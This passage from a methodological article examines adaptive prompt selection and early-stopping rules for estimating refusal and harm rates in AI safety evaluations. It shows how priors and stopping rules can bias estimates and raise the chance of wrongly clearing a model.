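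This allocation suits the threshold count but not every safety question. Refusal rates of 60% and 5% both count as failures at a 95% threshold, so the method assigns no value to distinguishing them. An evaluator who needs the worst prompt's harm rate would have to define the gain differently. Uneven allocation also makes the pooled refusal rate misleading. If one prompt with a 99% refusal rate gets 90 runs and another with a 50% rate gets 10, the model refuses about 94% of all runs, while the benchmark rate is 74.5%. The per-prompt posteriors are unaffected, so the evaluator can average those instead.

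Kher and colleagues compared the method with a round-robin baseline, which gives every prompt the same number of runs. On the two agent benchmarks, the greedy version needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average to reach the same accuracy, and on comparisons between two models' replies it needed fewer than half as many. The greedy version generally did slightly better than Thompson sampling.

On JailbreakBench with a threshold of 95%, the method saved no runs compared with round-robin. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all the prompts nearly all the time, so almost every prompt needed more runs to settle whether its refusal rate exceeded 95%, and round-robin already gives every prompt more runs. At a threshold of 80%, ten refusals are enough for a 97% probability that a prompt's rate exceeds the threshold, so the method could concentrate on the few doubtful prompts and saved 54% of the runs. The saving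 rose to 84% at a threshold of 50%. At 90%, the greedy version never reached and held the accuracy that round-robin had at the full budget.

The null result is the most important one for safety evaluations, which usually combine a well-trained model with a demanding threshold. The savings elsewhere also depend on how accuracy is measured. When Kher and colleagues measured error against the posterior that uses every stored run, round-robin's error on the GAIA questions at ten runs per task was 3.4 times the greedy version's. The ratio was only 1.11 when they measured error against the number of tasks whose observed success share exceeded the threshold. They reasonably note that 20 stored runs per task make this second reference noisy, but it remains unclear how much closer the greedy version gets to the true value.

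When an evaluator compares two models and chooses prompts separately for each, the models get different numbers of runs on the same prompt. Kher and colleagues therefore propose a joint rule that adds the expected gains for the two models and runs both on the chosen prompt. In a simulation where each model had one run for every two prompts, the joint rule identified the better model 84% of the time, against about 73% for round-robin. Separate greedy selection identified it 92% of the time, but gave the models equal numbers of runs on every prompt in only 6% of simulations. Outside the simulation, equal numbers let an evaluator run both models at the same moment, which exposes them to the same web pages and the same version of any filter.

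### Stopping when the interval is narrow

The optstop package, which Pilditch described in August 2026, decides when to stop rather than which prompt to run. After each batch of runs it recalculates a credible interval, by default with 97% probability, and stops when

$$W = \theta_U - \theta_L < \delta$$

where $\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$ are the ends of the interval and $\delta$ is a width that the evaluator chooses. With $\delta = 0.05$, the estimate is precise to about 2.5 percentage points on either side. The package applies the rule to single prompts and to groups of prompts, so it can end the runs of one prompt early or end the whole group. If the interval stays too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, a fallback rule ends the sampling anyway.

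An interval five percentage points wide is too coarse for rare harm. With a uniform prior and no harmful answers, the shortest 97% interval becomes narrower than 0.05 after 68 runs. A model with a 1% harm rate has about an even chance of completing those runs without a harmful answer. As a safeguard, when the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width by five before comparing it with $\delta$. In the same example, stopping would then take 348 runs without a harmful answer, and a model with a 1% harm rate would have a 3% chance of producing them. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would still have a 71% chance, so an evaluator who cares about rates that low needs a smaller $\delta$.

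The safeguard applies only to low success rates, because Pilditch designed it for rare successes at difficult tasks. An evaluator who records refusals as successes gets rates near 100%, where the package stops early without the safeguard. For the safeguard to apply, the evaluator has to record harmful answers as successes.

The two simulated estimates given earlier come from a test of this safeguard. Optstop stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7% when the safeguard was off, and after 910 runs with an estimate of 0.8% when it used the factor of five. Factors of 10 and 50 used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 available runs and improved the estimate only slightly. In this test the safeguard applied to any estimate below 10%, but the default limit is 1%. If the package compares that limit with the posterior estimate rather than the observed share, 2.7% would be too high to trigger the safeguard,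 and Optstop could still stop early under the default settings.

To test the savings, Pilditch ran nine evaluations to the end, each with about 200 tasks and ten runs per task, and noted where optstop would have stopped. The evaluations covered binary, graded and continuous scores at low, middle and high performance. Optstop would have cut between 57% and 97% of the runs. With binary scores, the kind closest to refusals or harmful answers, it would have cut 59% to 84%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early estimates differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

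These are good results for measuring ability, but they do not test the rare-harm case. The lowest success rate among the nine was about 5%, so the safeguard never took effect. The comparison with the full data also cannot reveal errors that both estimates share, such as those from drift or a biased judge.

Some of the largest savings came from skipping tasks altogether. One evaluation with continuous scores stopped after 54 runs, which covered only 54 of its 200 tasks. That is enough to estimate an average, but if one prompt in a benchmark of 200 always produced harm, an evaluator who stopped after 54 randomly chosen prompts would miss it 73% of the time.

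When Pilditch replayed each data set in 15 random orders, the savings with graded scores rose from 57–92% in the original order to 96–97%, while the savings with binary and continuous scores changed little. The early interval contained the full-data estimate in all 90 replays. This is reassuring about the effect of order, but the full-data estimate is itself only an estimate of the true rate.

### The 80% coverage figure

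In a separate simulation with known true rates, Pilditch found that the 94% credible intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. Sample sizes were fixed at 20, 50 or 100 prompts with ten runs each, so early stopping cannot be the cause of the low coverage.

Pilditch attributes the gap to finite samples and to the model's indirect way of estimating the population average. The variance formula from the previous section suggests a more specific explanation. The interval in optstop is for the average rate of the tested prompts, but the simulation's true value was the average for the population those prompts were drawn from. The simulated rates had a concentration of 10, so with ten runs per prompt, the choice of prompts and the runs contribute equal variance. An interval that accounts for only the variance from the runs is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and a 94% interval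 would then cover the population average about 82% of the time. This calculation also predicts an average interval width of about 0.07 for average rates between 10% and 90%, as the simulation found.

If that explanation is right, the intervals may be sound for the tested prompts, and the shortfall appears only when someone generalizes to new ones. The stopping rule has the same limitation, because the interval can reach the target width while the uncertainty about new prompts is still much larger.

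### Bayesian validity and frequentist coverage

Under the stopping rule principle, the posterior is right for someone who believes the prior and the likelihood, but intervals from repeated evaluations of one model may still contain its true rate more or less often than stated.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model's harm rate is 1%, and the evaluator stops at the first harmful answer. This takes 100 runs on average, so it costs the same as a plan with 100 runs. The table gives the average of the posterior mean over many repetitions of each plan:

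| Prior on the harm rate | 100 planned runs | Stop at the first harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1.0% | 1.2% |

When harm happens to appear early, the evaluation stops with a high estimate, and no later runs bring it down. The observed share has the same problem and averages 4.7%.

A Bayesian can reply that the table fixes the true rate at 1%, whereas the posterior is meant to be right on average over rates drawn from the prior. If harm rates really followed a uniform distribution, the overestimates for safe models would balance the underestimates for dangerous ones. Statisticians call this property calibration. When simulated rates are drawn from the prior, a claim is true in 95% of the evaluations that end by giving it a posterior probability of 95%, whatever the stopping rule.

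The reply works only if the simulated rates are drawn from the prior. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* accepts the mathematics but concludes that calibration means little in practice when people use a prior for convenience and don't fully believe it. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) makes the same objection and examines a stronger form of calibration that would remain meaningful for default priors. Nearly all default priors fail it under optional stopping. Both papers are about comparing hypotheses, but the objection applies equally to harm rates, since almost nobody believes that a safety-trained model is as likely to have a harm rate of 90% as 1%, as a uniform prior implies.

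A mistaken prior does more damage when it also affects when sampling stops. Suppose an evaluator clears a model once the posterior probability of a harm rate below 1% reaches 95%. With a uniform prior, the evaluator needs 298 clean runs, and with Beta(1, 99), 200. With Beta(1, 458), the prior from an expert's bound of "at most 1% harm", the probability is already 99%, so the evaluator would clear the model before running it.

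Take a model whose true harm rate is 1.5%, which should not pass. The table compares the chance of clearing it after exactly 1,000 runs with the chance of clearing it at the first opportunity under the stopping rule:

| Prior on the harm rate | Cleared after 1,000 planned runs | Cleared at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.3% | 4.9% |

With 1,000 planned runs, the optimistic prior adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk, because it is worth 100 runs of information and the 1,000 real runs outweigh it. Under the stopping rule it adds almost four points, because the evaluation ends after 200 clean runs, when the prior still supplies a third of the total information.

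Even without an optimistic prior, each later opportunity to stop adds to the risk of passing the model. If the harm rate is exactly 1%, an evaluator with a uniform prior has a 5.0% chance of getting the 298 clean runs needed to stop. If the evaluator continues after a harmful answer, the next chance to stop comes at 472 runs with one harmful answer, which raises the total chance of passing to 7.6%. With an unlimited budget, the model would be certain to pass eventually.

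Choosing prompts adaptively creates a similar problem, because the prior influences which prompts get any data. On JailbreakBench, the greedy method of Kher and colleagues had run only 51% of the prompts after an average of two runs per prompt, and it did not reach all of them until the average was four. Until then, the estimates for the remaining prompts came entirely from the prior. The choice of prior also changed the error on this benchmark more under the greedy method than under round-robin. The reverse was true on the other three benchmarks at five runs per prompt.

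The stopping rule principle does not cover the data-dependent prior that optstop uses for single prompts, as Pilditch acknowledges. He argues that this prior has negligible influence by the time a prompt's interval is narrow enough to stop, and the figures for a prompt with unanimous results support this. Such a prompt needs about 60 runs before its 97% interval is narrower than five points, and by then the data-dependent part of the prior has shrunk to about 0.005 of a run. The principle does cover the prior for groups of prompts, which does not depend on the data, but that prior is centered on a 50% rate, which can be badly wrong for rare harm.

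An evaluator who wants to stop early can limit the resulting errors by requiring a minimum number of runs on every prompt and checking the results only at a few planned points. Before the first run, the evaluator can simulate the complete plan, including the stopping rule, at fixed harm rates such as 0.1%, 1% and 5% to see how often it would pass a model that should fail.
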